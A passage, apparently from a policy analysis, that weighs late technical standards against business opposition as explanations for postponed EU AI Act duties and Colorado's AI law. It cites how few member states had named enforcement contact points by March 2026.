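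EU lawmakers gave a different explanation, saying that technical standards and national regulators were not ready. The evidence for this is good. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which office would be the single contact point for enforcement, according to Yicai (2026), a Chinese business news outlet. Developers of systemic-risk models, by contrast, had a finished code of practice and a single regulator. The two duties on artificial content also fit this explanation better than the hypothesis. Deployers, the larger group, had to disclose deepfakes on time, which takes only a notice, while providers got the extra four months to build hidden marks into their software.

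Late standards do not explain what happened in Colorado, where the law did not depend on any unfinished standard. They also do not explain why the EU softened the duty on staff training, a change lawmakers justified by the burden on smaller companies. The two explanations, late standards and business opposition, also overlap. A law that covers hiring, credit, schools and medical devices needs many standards and regulators, so it is more likely to run late, and it also attracts more opponents. If the standards are ready by December 2027 and EU lawmakers postpone the high-risk rules again, opposition from the many businesses covered will be the more convincing explanation.
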